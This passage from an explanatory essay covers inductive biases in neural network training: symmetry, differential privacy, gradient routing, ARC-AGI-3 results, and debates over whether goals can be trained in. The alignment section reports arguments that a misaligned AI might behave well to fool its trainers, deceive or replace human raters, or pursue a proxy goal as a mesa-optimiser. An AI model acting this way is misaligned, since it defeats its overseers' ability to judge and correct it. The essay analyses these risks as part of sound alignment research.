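Pascanu and colleagues discuss the objection that a change in how the model builds its weights can do whatever a change of optimiser can, as $\phi$ illustrates, so researchers might as well fix the optimiser and vary only the model. They accept this but reply that some properties may be easier to obtain through the optimiser. For instance, someone fine-tuning a large pretrained model usually cannot change its architecture but can choose how to update it.

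The other objection is that people should not design biases by hand, and networks should learn what they need from data. Pascanu and colleagues answer that every training method has biases, so researchers might as well understand and choose them. That is a fair reply, but it does not explain how to tell which bias a task needs.

### Symmetry built into the architecture

An architecture can make some properties independent of training. Take the requirement that an addition network give the same output for $a+b$ and $b+a$. A worst-case loss searches for violations, but a trainer can rule them out by averaging the network's output over both orders:

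$$F_w(a,b)=\tfrac12\big[f_w(a,b)+f_w(b,a)\big].$$

Swapping $a$ and $b$ only swaps the two terms, so $F_w$ has the symmetry for every setting of the weights, including the initial one, and for numbers of any length. As with the worst-case loss, the sums may still be wrong.

Some image classifiers handle shifts in the same way. A convolutional network applies one small filter at every position of an image, and *global average pooling* averages the results. Suppose the image is a single row of pixels, $(0,1,3,0)$, that wraps around at the ends. The filter subtracts each pixel from the next one and replaces negative results with zero, which gives $(1,2,0,0)$ and an average of 0.75. Any shift of the image only reorders these values, so the average stays the same. For example, shifting the image to $(0,0,1,3)$ gives $(0,1,2,0)$.

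Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, asked whether ordinary networks can learn a symmetry from examples instead. They rotated MNIST digits to eight angles, then trained networks on nine of the digits at every angle and on the tenth at every angle except upright. A network that had learned that rotating a digit doesn't change which digit it is would recognise the tenth digit when upright.

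A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did well on new images of the digits and angles they had trained on, but considerably worse on the pose left out of training. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help, so there was no sign of grokking. Accuracy on the missing pose rose when the training set contained more angles, because the nearest training angles then looked more like the missing one.

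Perin and Deny explain this with the kernel theory of very wide networks. The output for an upright 5 depends on how strongly the kernel couples that image to each training image. Slightly tilted 5s push the output toward the right answer, and similar-looking images of other digits push it away. The theory predicts correct classification when the classes are far apart and images of the same digit at neighbouring angles are close together. It contains no separate mechanism by which seeing other digits at every angle would teach the network about rotation in general.

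When the architecture has the symmetry, the same theory predicts perfect generalisation. On shifted digits, a convolutional network with global average pooling reached zero error, to numerical precision. The theory gives no such guarantee for a convolutional network with a fully connected last layer, which generalised poorly. It also gives no guarantee for rotations when the network uses pooling, although the pooling network's errors on rotated digits were remarkably low.

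Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks lack a mechanism for learning symmetries not built into them, which goes beyond their evidence. Their theory holds the kernel fixed, and networks that grok modular addition do learn a cyclic structure from part of the addition table, though each number occurs in many training pairs. Perin and Deny also cite proofs that training on every transformed copy of every example makes the average of many networks symmetric, even on new inputs.

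Building a symmetry into a network requires the trainer to know it beforehand and the task to have it. A network whose output stays the same however the image is rotated cannot tell a 6 from a 9, because each looks like the other upside down.

### Limiting what one example can change

Differential privacy is also a guarantee, but it applies to the training procedure. Let $M(D)$ be the model that a randomised procedure produces from the dataset $D$. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-*differentially private* if

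$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

for every set $S$ of possible models and every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example. For instance, $S$ might be all the models that reveal a certain person's phone number. If training without that person's record produces such a model with probability one in a million, then training with it at $\varepsilon=2$ does so with probability at most about 7.4 in a million, plus $\delta$.

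No loss on a model's outputs can express this privacy condition. One training procedure might ignore its data and always return the same weights, while another happens to compute those weights from the data. The two models have the same outputs and so the same loss, even though the first procedure is perfectly private and the second may not be private at all.

The usual way to satisfy the definition is DP-SGD, which changes how training combines the examples' gradients. It first *clips* each gradient $g_i$, shortening it to a chosen length $C$ if it is longer. With $C=1$, the gradient $(3,4)$ has length 5 and becomes $(0.6,0.8)$. DP-SGD then adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to the sum:

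$$\tilde g=\frac1B\left(\sum_{i\in\text{batch}} g_i\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right)+\sigma C z\right).$$

Here $B$ is the batch size, $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise, and $z$ contains an independent standard normal number for each weight.

Clipping ensures that adding or removing any one example changes the sum of gradients by at most $C$. The added noise obscures a change of that size, which limits how much anyone can infer from the step about whether the example was present. A separate calculation bounds the total leakage over all steps, taking into account that random batches usually leave out any given example. The finished weights depend on the data only through these noisy gradients, so the bound holds for them too. The proof needs no assumption about the architecture or about which minimiser training reaches.

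*VaultGemma* reports a guarantee of $\varepsilon\le2$ and $\delta\le1.1\times10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Training took 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences per batch, and $\sigma$ was about 0.61. If every sequence in a batch pushes a weight the same way by $0.01C$, the pushes add up to about $5{,}180C$, far above the noise of $0.61C$. A single sequence can contribute at most $C$. DP-SGD therefore favours shared features over private ones, much as the average gradient does, but with a provable limit on each sequence's influence. It does not protect against shortcuts that many examples share.

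The noise is still costly because it affects all of the model's billion or so weights. Its total length is about $19{,}000C$. The clipped gradients could add up to $518{,}000C$ if they all agreed, but in practice they partly cancel. This is why private training needs such large batches, and it helps explain the model's lower scores:

| Model | HellaSwag (plausible endings) | ARC-Easy (school science) | TriviaQA (general knowledge) |
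|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B, private | 39.1% | 51.8% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B, not private | 61.0% | 71.3% | 39.8% |
| GPT-2 1.5B, not private | 47.9% | 51.1% | 6.0% |

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares the factual accuracy of text generated by VaultGemma, Gemma 3 and GPT-2. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, Gemma 3 50.4% and GPT-2 39.1%. Differentially private training explains only part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma also uses the architecture and training recipe of the older Gemma 2.

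The guarantee is weaker for repeated text. Some documents could appear in the training data up to seven times, and the calculation treats each copy as a separate example. The standard bound for seven copies multiplies $\varepsilon$ by seven, which raises the factor $e^\varepsilon$ from 7.4 to more than a million. The guarantee gives no meaningful protection to a fact that appears on thousands of web pages.

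In practice the model did better than this bound requires. The team detected no memorisation in a test that used 50-token openings from about a million training samples.

### Limiting which weights an example can change

*Gradient routing* leaves the size of an example's influence alone and restricts where it goes. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method, which in its simplest form changes the weights by

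$$-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n m_i\odot\nabla_w\ell_i.$$

The trainer chooses a mask $m_i$ for each kind of example, with a 1 for every weight that those examples may change and a 0 for every other weight. The mask does not affect the loss.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used a version of this to remove knowledge of biology from a language model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved some units in every layer for biology. Text labelled as biology changed only the reserved weights. They switched the reserved units off for text clearly about other subjects, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. Text with an uncertain label could change all the weights. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

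Routing was meant to make the model worse at biology. At any given loss on other subjects, it did so more effectively than the obvious alternative of leaving biology articles out of the training data. Routing slowed training on general knowledge by 6%.

Cloud and colleagues attribute such results to *absorption*. Once the reserved units can predict biology text, they also lower the loss on unlabelled biology text, which shrinks the gradient for learning that material in the rest of the network. This resembles gradient starvation, except that the trainer intends one part of the network to reduce the gradient to another.

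Shilov and colleagues also tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on biology. The routed model needed 92 million tokens to match an ordinary model's biology loss, as did a model trained on strictly filtered data. A model that had learned biology and then had that knowledge suppressed with another method, RMU, needed only 13 million. This suggests that routing had kept most of the knowledge out of the remaining weights, whereas RMU had mainly hidden it.

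Routing guarantees that a labelled example never directly updates a protected weight. This makes those weights less likely to contain biology knowledge but does not rule it out, because unlabelled biology examples can still change every weight. In tests on small models, with 8 to 64 million weights, this leakage fell as the models grew. Cloud and colleagues also warn that results are sensitive to which data and which region the trainer chooses. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) extends the approach to models made of many subnetworks, called experts, by confining hazardous knowledge to experts that the trainer can remove.

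Routing can also help when no reward expresses the wanted behaviour. Cloud and colleagues trained a network to move around a small grid and reach diamond squares, not ghost squares. The reward differed between the two only on observed squares, and the network's input showed which squares were observed. Ordinary training on this reward produced a network that avoided observed ghosts but went to nearby unobserved ones.

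With routing, observed successes at each kind of square updated a separate module, and the researchers then steered the network with the diamond module alone. When 5% of squares were observed, routing did about as well as the other methods did with six times as many observed. The method works only if the diamond module behaves sensibly on its own, which is not certain in more complicated settings.

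### Search without a fixed objective

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examined networks produced by a process with no target. The networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture came from a small network that takes a pixel's position as input and outputs its colour. Users saw 15 pictures, chose the ones they liked, and received mutated offspring. An evolutionary algorithm, NEAT, changed the networks' weights and gradually added units and connections.

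One line of pictures led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the network that drew it into standard layers without changing what it computed. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it with SGD to draw the skull. The two pictures looked identical, so the two networks gave the same output for essentially every input they could receive.

A hidden unit also has a value at every pixel, so researchers can display its values as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the SGD network, the units showed irregular patches, and symmetry appeared only at the output. Changing one weight in the evolved network could open the mouth or make one eye wink, while such changes in the SGD network distorted the skull.

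Kumar and colleagues call the SGD network's representation *fractured*, because it computes the two similar sides separately, and *entangled*, because unrelated features change together. Since the two networks' outputs match, the difference in representation matters only if someone wants to modify the network or train it further.

They suspect the order of learning is responsible. The skull's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like a face, so later features could build on that symmetry, whereas SGD fitted the finished picture from the start. *Easing Optimization Paths* (Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes, 2025) describes how gradient descent can create duplicate paths. If an input contains the same information twice, one gradient step strengthens the paths from both copies, although either would be enough.

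Odonnat and colleagues also tested the effect of training order in a small transformer that adds the first five numbers of a sequence modulo 4. When they trained it on the same task modulo 2 first, its internal representation came to group sequences by their exact sum. Training only on the harder modulo 4 task did not produce this structure at that size.

The Picbreeder comparison is too small to support a general claim about SGD. It covers the skull and two other pictures, out of thousands that users found. Kumar and colleagues chose which weight changes to display, though they published all of them and say the selection is representative. A network's features could also look disorderly only because they are spread across several units. Kumar and colleagues checked this by looking at combinations of units and at random directions in weight space, and the difference between the Picbreeder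 and SGD networks remained.

The cause is harder to settle, because Picbreeder differs from SGD training in several ways besides lacking a fixed objective. People chose the parents, and people tend to like symmetry. NEAT started from tiny networks and selected the type of each unit as it went along. Each target picture also came from an evolved network, so there was certainly a compact way to draw it, which may not be true of a photograph.

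Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier study by Woolley and Stanley in which NEAT had to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks were larger than the originals, which suggests that the objective, not NEAT, caused the difference. But size is only indirect evidence of disorder. Kumar and colleagues have observed orderly structure in a few evolved networks but have not isolated its cause. They do not claim that Picbreeder's method is better or that SGD always leads to fracture.

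Other evidence suggests that ordinary training does not always produce fractured representations. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) argues that transformers can represent independent parts of a situation in separate directions. Three parts with ten possible states each would need 27 dimensions this way, while a joint representation could need 1,000.

Two of Kumar's co-authors, Lehman and Stanley, have since helped develop a way to encourage regular structure with gradient descent. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) train one network on a task and a second to compress and reconstruct the first's internal activity. The first network's loss includes a learned penalty for activity that is hard to reconstruct, so the method does change the total loss. Networks trained this way to draw a Picbreeder butterfly had visibly more regular internal patterns.

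Sheppard and colleagues also trained transformers on division modulo 97. With weight decay alone, a typical run took about 79,000 steps to generalise, and adding the new penalty cut this by a factor of about 12. Finding regular structure may therefore not require an open-ended search. However, this speed-up is for the fastest version they tried, and it counts only the transformer's steps, not the work of training the second network.

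## What large models show about generality

Large language models can translate, write programs and solve mathematics problems, although their loss has no term for breadth across tasks. This breadth does not imply generality, since a model may do many things because its training data cover them, and still fail on inputs that the data leave out. Researchers have worked out the rule that some small networks learned for modular addition, but for the largest models they mostly have test scores and seldom know what the training data contained.

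### Why sceptics expected little

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that training for a task produces skill at that task and need not produce anything else. The skill can come from knowledge that engineers build in or from training data. Chollet gives the example of a table that stores situations with the right action for each, and treats a new situation like the most similar stored one. With enough data, such a table can master any video game. A game with 10 on/off switches has only 1,024 situations, but a game with 40 has over a trillion, so there the table must rely on its measure of similarity, which does not improve with more data.

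Chollet's historical example is chess. In the 1970s, many researchers thought that a chess program would need planning and other general abilities, because human players use them. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by searching through moves, and its methods were useful only for similar board games. Chollet concluded that any process that pursues a fixed objective, including gradient descent, tends to take shortcuts like this, so anyone who wants generality has to optimise for it directly.

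Chollet thought the deep learning of 2019 worked much like the table. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, beat top players after practising for the equivalent of 45,000 years. Within days of its public release, non-champion players had found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet allowed that later methods might generalise further, but said that high skill alone could never show that they did. A test would also have to account for what the system knew beforehand and how much data it had seen.

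The 2025 essay *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* makes a related argument about *self-supervised learning*, in which a model learns to predict parts of its training data, such as the next word. The loss rewards learning every pattern in the data, whether or not anyone cares about it. If 70% of players make the same mistake in a chess position, the model minimizes cross-entropy by giving that mistake a probability of 0.7. The essay contrasts the several gigabytes of recorded chess games with Stockfish, a leading chess program that takes up 3 or 4 megabytes.

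Predicting strong players' moves requires knowing how they play, so the loss also rewards learning good chess. The essay accepts this, and adds that a user may have to ask the model to play like a champion. Its main claim is that a model that learns everything has too little capacity left for what matters. It bases this on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method beats another when averaged over every possible problem. But as Chollet points out, the theorem weights all possible problems equally, and the problems in our universe are not evenly distributed. The theorem therefore does not show that learning broadly must leave a model worse at useful skills.

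The essay makes the testable prediction that as newer self-supervised models improve on traditional benchmarks, they will barely improve at new games at least as complex as chess.

### Games built to be new

The closest test so far is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. The foundation describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player isn't told the controls, the rules or the goal and has to work them out by acting, then use them in later levels that combine several mechanics.

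The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as their two separate solutions combined. For example, if each solution took 100 lines, a joint program of 100 lines or fewer would fail the games. The 110 games used for scoring are private, and the foundation deliberately made them unlike the 25 public ones.

A model that completes a level in $a$ actions scores $(h/a)^2$, with a small allowance for beating the human baseline $h$, which is roughly the median among people who completed the level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. Testers stop the model once it has taken five times as many actions as the baseline, so a model that completed every level just within this limit would score 4%.

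When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same kind of test and 99.9% under another.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this does not mean that a typical person can solve them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for inclusion if at least two of them finished it.

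### Why a second harness gave 99.9%

A *harness* is the software around a model that passes it each new frame and determines what it keeps from earlier turns. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compress the history when it gets too long.

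| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered, so Astra's main difficulty in the Standard harness seems to have been keeping track of what it had already worked out. The same two features had helped its predecessor, as the title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) indicates.

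Only the Standard scores allow a fair comparison between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% because the two figures come from different harnesses. But the adapter is arguably the better test of whether Astra can discover a game's rules, since it lets the model remember its earlier reasoning, as human players do.

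Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. Prompt optimisation can't explain the 62.7%, because the Standard harness is the same minimal, provider-neutral interface for every model.

Other harnesses include a strategy for the games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. They report that Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, compared with 13.33% in ARC Prize's own test. Nobody has verified the higher figure, and the public games are easier. The team also used a higher reasoning setting to rerun games that had poor results, and kept the better score. Because people designed the method,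 the result isn't due to the model alone.

A harness that helps a model on one game does not always help it on another. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness developed on a few public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another game.

### How the predictions have fared

The essay's exact prediction remains untested. The ARC-AGI-3 games usually take people a few minutes, and at most 20, so they are much simpler than chess. Astra is also not purely self-supervised. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on pretraining (the self-supervised stage), reinforcement learning and alignment. Consistent with the essay, models with pretraining alone still did poorly in March 2026 even on ARC-AGI-1, a set of static puzzles from 2019, according to the foundation.

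But the essay also concluded that the industry's bet on self-supervised models would fail, because such models would keep failing at novel, difficult problems. Later evidence, including the games, has gone against this broader conclusion. *AI #196*, thezvi's newsletter from November 2026, reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. No training set could have contained the proof. The report does not establish how much of the work Claude did, and the model may have used familiar techniques, but combining them in new ways is part of solving a new problem.

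A commenter on the essay saw reason to expect progress because checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. A model can attempt many problems and train on the attempts that pass the check. The essay's author agreed that a smaller model might usefully check something specific and objective, but doubted that it could judge the quality of answers in general.

Chollet's view has become more specific since 2019. In January 2025 he said, as quoted by Simon Willison, that passing ARC-AGI-1 shows "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to adapt to the unfamiliar, but gives little indication of how much. Later that year, in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) said that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". His foundation attributes the progress since 2024 mainly to models that reason at length before answering.

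In September 2026, ARC Prize called Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected even a system able to solve the games might need many more actions than people. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still does not call it AGI (artificial general intelligence), because the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most real-world problems.

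By Chollet's 2019 standard, skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to learn a broad range of new skills. ARC-AGI-3 comes much closer to this than chess does, so Astra's result on it is evidence against the view that training on tasks produces only skill at those tasks. The strength of this evidence depends on what Astra was trained on beforehand.

### Uneven performance

In 2025, models often failed when someone made a familiar kind of problem slightly harder, which would not happen to a model that always computed the rule. ARC-AGI-2 kept the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 but required more steps of reasoning. OpenAI's o3 had made a breakthrough on the older puzzles but barely reached 1% to 2% on the newer ones, according to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*. People could still solve the new puzzles, though they took about 300 seconds on each instead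 of 30. Later models have made rapid progress on ARC-AGI-2.

Large models now handle long inputs better, at least on one test. Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race as Gemini 4 Argon leads* lists scores on GraphWalks, a benchmark for long inputs, of 99.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 98.7% for Astra and 90.6% for Claude Opus 5.5. On the Vals Index, which covers work in areas such as finance, law and coding, Gemini 4 Argon scored 68.9%, Astra 63.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 67.0%.

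The two benchmarks differ in difficulty as well as content, so the lower scores don't prove that the models lack a general rule. But the scores do fit a pattern that *ARC-AGI-3* describes, in which reasoning models do best where they have plenty of background knowledge and a program can check the answers exactly. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, expects Astra to follow the same pattern. Marcus has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he was pleased to see Astra build them, but he considers it an open question how robust this ability is.

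Newer models are not better at everything either. In *AI #197*, thezvi judged in December 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra had become more intelligent but less useful in many ways. This is one user's impression, but it suggests that progress on hard problems can come with losses elsewhere.

### Does the loss account for the differences?

Comparing models with the same pretraining loss would help to show whether that loss determines how general a model is. The harness experiments do this in a limited way. Sol's weights, and therefore its loss on any text, were the same whether it scored 13% or 95% on the public games. So the pretraining loss does not determine a model's score, and a low score does not necessarily mean that the weights lack the ability. But these experiments used only one model, so they cannot show whether two models with equal losses would have learned different rules. In the experiment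 with 100 copies of BERT, models with nearly the same test score did differ greatly on misleading sentences, though BERT is tiny by current standards.

OpenAI has published how the *perplexity* of its pretrained models has changed over time, thezvi reports. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average cross-entropy, so a model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. Researchers can use these figures to see whether abilities rise as the loss falls, but not to isolate the effect of the loss, because successive models also differ in size, data and later training.

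The same problem affects the comparison between Opus 4.6, Sol and Astra. Developers change the data, scale, reinforcement learning and tools from one model to the next, and outsiders see only the combined effect. Even for a single model, the published description of the data is often vague. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's document on that model lists the usual variety of data sources.

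### Wider coverage or a computed rule

*ARC-AGI-3* describes how training data can come to cover a test even if nobody leaks the test. A developer asks a model to invent puzzles like those in the benchmark, has it solve them, checks the solutions with a program, and trains on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of puzzles, almost any new puzzle resembles something in the training set.

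The foundation believes that this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, deliberately or not. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, when given a grid of plain numbers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the benchmark's colours but were not mentioned in the prompt. This is good evidence that the training data contained ARC puzzles, but it does not show how many, or whether the model solved new puzzles by their resemblance to ones in the training data.

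ARC-AGI-3 is harder to cover in training, because its private games differ from the public ones and from each other. But developers had more than five months between its release and Astra's test, and they could have generated thousands of similar games. The foundation tries to discount scores that come from such preparation, but it cannot inspect a secret training set. Its scoring counts the actions a model takes within a game, but not earlier practice.

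Even if Astra did train on thousands of grid games, it could still be working out the rules of each new one, because practice on games with different rules works like meta-learning. Its notes suggest that it does this. It recorded objects, controls and mechanisms in a compact notation of its own and wrote plans as sequences of operations. In a further test where it could run code, ARC Prize saw Astra write a program to navigate a maze, extend it when guards appeared, and check its predictions against what happened. A table of stored moves would not produce these notes, programs or checks. The notes are weaker evidence than decoded weights, because what a model writes may not match its internal computation, but the resulting plans worked in unfamiliar games with few wasted moves.

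On this reading, wide coverage of grid games would have produced a general method for grid games that might be of little use elsewhere. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises this concern about Chollet's whole approach, suggesting that it may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

An experiment could separate the two explanations if researchers knew the training data. They would group new games by similarity to the nearest training game, perhaps using the foundation's comparison of program lengths, and make sure the groups were equally hard for people. If a model scored 95% on games similar to its training games, 60% on less similar ones and 10% on games with new mechanics, coverage would explain most of its success. If it scored about 95% on every group, it would have to be working out the rules. Researchers could also remove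 every game with some mechanic, such as gravity, from the training data and test the retrained model on those games. Perin and Deny did much the same when they withheld one digit in one pose, but retraining a frontier model is far more expensive.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an extreme test of generality called the "Einstein Test". Developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, 2026). Success would be very hard to attribute to the training data already covering the answer, provided that no later physics had slipped in. Failure would be much less informative, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too and the model would have far less text to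 learn from than current models do.

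## Whether goals and values can be trained in

A researcher can check whether a network has learned addition by giving it new sums. Goals are harder to check, because a system that has the intended goal and one that only aims to pass the test may give the same answers. Researchers call a system *aligned* if its goals are the ones its developers intended, and *misaligned* otherwise. The dispute over whether a loss on outputs can produce alignment was theoretical at first, and experiments on language models have only recently begun to provide evidence.

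### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case that nobody can yet train chosen goals and values into an AI. His research institute, MIRI, publishes the 2022 list in which he made it, which gives reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. Points 16 to 19 of the list concern losses and rewards.

Yudkowsky argues in point 16 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" that training hard on an exact loss does not produce a system that represents this loss internally and keeps pursuing it in new conditions. His evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people do not pursue that as a goal, and they even invented contraception.

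Point 17 is the more general claim that nobody has a general way to put a chosen inner property into a system or to verify that it is there. Trainers can only shape outward behaviour that a loss can score, and a misaligned system might behave well to fool them.

Yudkowsky argues in point 18 that the score itself is unreliable. If people rate the outputs, they will rate a false answer as highly as a true one when they believe it, and a powerful system could also get high ratings by deceiving or replacing the raters. In point 19, he argues that a loss depends on things the trainer can measure, such as the image from a camera, but people care about what is in front of the camera. He knows of no way to use a loss to make a system care about what is actually there, though he allows that it might happen by accident, as it partly did in humans.

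Together with his earlier points about unfamiliar situations, this gives the following argument:

1. A loss scores only the outputs that a system gives in training.
2. Systems with different goals can give the same outputs in training.
3. The loss therefore does not determine which of these goals training produces.
4. Nobody has a general method for choosing the goal by other means, or for checking which goal a finished system has.
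5. A powerful system will face situations unlike its training, where different goals lead to different actions.
6. So nobody can currently build a powerful system and rely on it to have the goal they chose.

The first three steps are hard to dispute, for the same reason that a network can add three-digit numbers correctly and fail at four digits. Most of the disagreement is about step 4. Yudkowsky's wording is broad, since he denies that anyone can systematically get even a bit of information into the inner system. Weight-sparse training does put a chosen inner property into every network it produces, and gradient routing largely controls where a network stores information about biology. But each method works for one kind of property, and neither property is a goal.

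Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible in principle. He thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He worries that they will have to succeed on the first serious attempt, without the textbook.

He also explains why he expects abilities to carry over to new situations better than goals do. When a system has a false belief, its predictions fail and training corrects the belief. Nothing comparable corrects a goal that fits the training cases but differs elsewhere. For a fixed training set this contrast is weaker than it looks, because the loss also doesn't correct a wrong rule for seven-digit sums if the set contains none. But a system that keeps learning can discover that its sums are wrong, whereas a mistaken goal may never cause a failed prediction.

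### Several goals behind the same behaviour

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, had already analysed step 2 for one kind of network. They consider a network that searches through possible actions or plans for those that score high on an objective it represents internally. They call it a *mesa-optimiser*, to distinguish it from the training algorithm. If $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\pi$ for a policy (a way of choosing actions), then in the ideal case

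$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big],\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\big].$$

Training selects the weights whose policy scores best on the trainer's objective, $O_{\text{base}}$. The network's own objective, $O_{\text{mesa}}$, affects this selection only through the policy, so two internal objectives that lead to the same actions throughout training get the same score.

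Suppose a trainer rewards a network for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. A network that seeks doors and one that seeks red things earn the same reward during training, but they would go to different places in a maze with a blue door and a red object.

That ambiguity comes from the training mazes, so the trainer can remove it by painting some doors blue. The ambiguity in another of their examples is harder to remove. Pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay in the training data shows that the reward comes from the lamp and not the button. But a network that values button presses and one that values light both press the button as often as they can, so training cannot distinguish them, because it selects on behaviour.

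Hubinger and colleagues also give two reasons why training might favour an unintended objective. First, pursuing a proxy can take less computation than pursuing the intended objective. For example, a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which is much harder than disliking pain. Second, there are many more unintended objectives than intended ones, so some of them will probably be simpler than the intended one.

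They say that no complete theory predicts when these problems will occur. Like Yudkowsky, they use evolution as an example, but they rely on it much less. They treat it only as an analogy and, to some extent, a proof that such a mismatch can exist, and they do not expect the comparison to hold up under close scrutiny.

### Does the loss have to describe the goal?

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thinks this way of talking about losses is misleading. In his view, a loss is a source of weight updates, so a trainer should judge it by what those updates do to the network, and it need not describe the goal. Someone who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first reward it for lifting its front paws, as a step toward standing. The extra loss on the slope of each line in the parity experiment worked in a similar way.

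If Turner is right, points 18 and 19 matter less. Even if no function of ratings or camera images is safe to maximise, this is a problem only if training produces systems that try to maximise one. Turner says nobody knows how to make a system care about its reward signal either. He also thinks evolution is the wrong comparison. During a lifetime, a brain learns by many small updates from its own reward signals, which is much closer to how networks learn, and this process has given billions of people their values.

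Turner's reply does not answer point 17. He agrees that nobody knows how to reliably give a superintelligent system values compatible with human ones, and he expects the main difficulty to be that the updates may instil unwanted values. Another researcher replied that it still helps to ask whether bad behaviour would get a high loss, because training tends to correct behaviour that does. The researcher also wanted to see Turner's approach predict the behaviour of existing models better than the usual approach does.

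Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, gives the loss a larger role. In *Response to Blake Richards*, he points out that AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing itself, would learn to lose at chess if someone changed its reward function. He then asks which loss functions would make a brain-like AI try to bring about a flourishing world, or at least not try to exterminate humanity. He says nobody knows the answer to either question.

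Byrnes suggests looking for clues in the human brain. He thinks that genes largely fix the wiring of less than 10% of its volume, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and that this part supplies innate drives, which act as loss functions for the rest. If researchers worked out the drives behind friendship and envy, they would know how to build AI with human-like moral intuitions, though this does not entirely reassure him, given how humans behave.

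A commenter on his essay objected that choosing the right loss is the wrong way to think about the problem, because a system's architecture matters much more. The commenter claimed that for any reward function, someone could design an agent that earns a huge reward and destroys the world, but that some architectures are useful with the right reward and never destroy the world under any reward.

Byrnes agreed that a reward function alone does not determine what an agent will do, and that perhaps no loss would produce the goals people want. But he thought the loss matters far more than details such as the number of layers. The broader design does matter, but it comes with its own losses. For example, a system that models the world needs a loss for its predictions. He considered the claim about safe architectures trivial if a very weak agent counts as useful. If the claim covers powerful agents,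 it amounts to a complete solution to AI safety, and he wanted to see the details.

### Counting the possible goals

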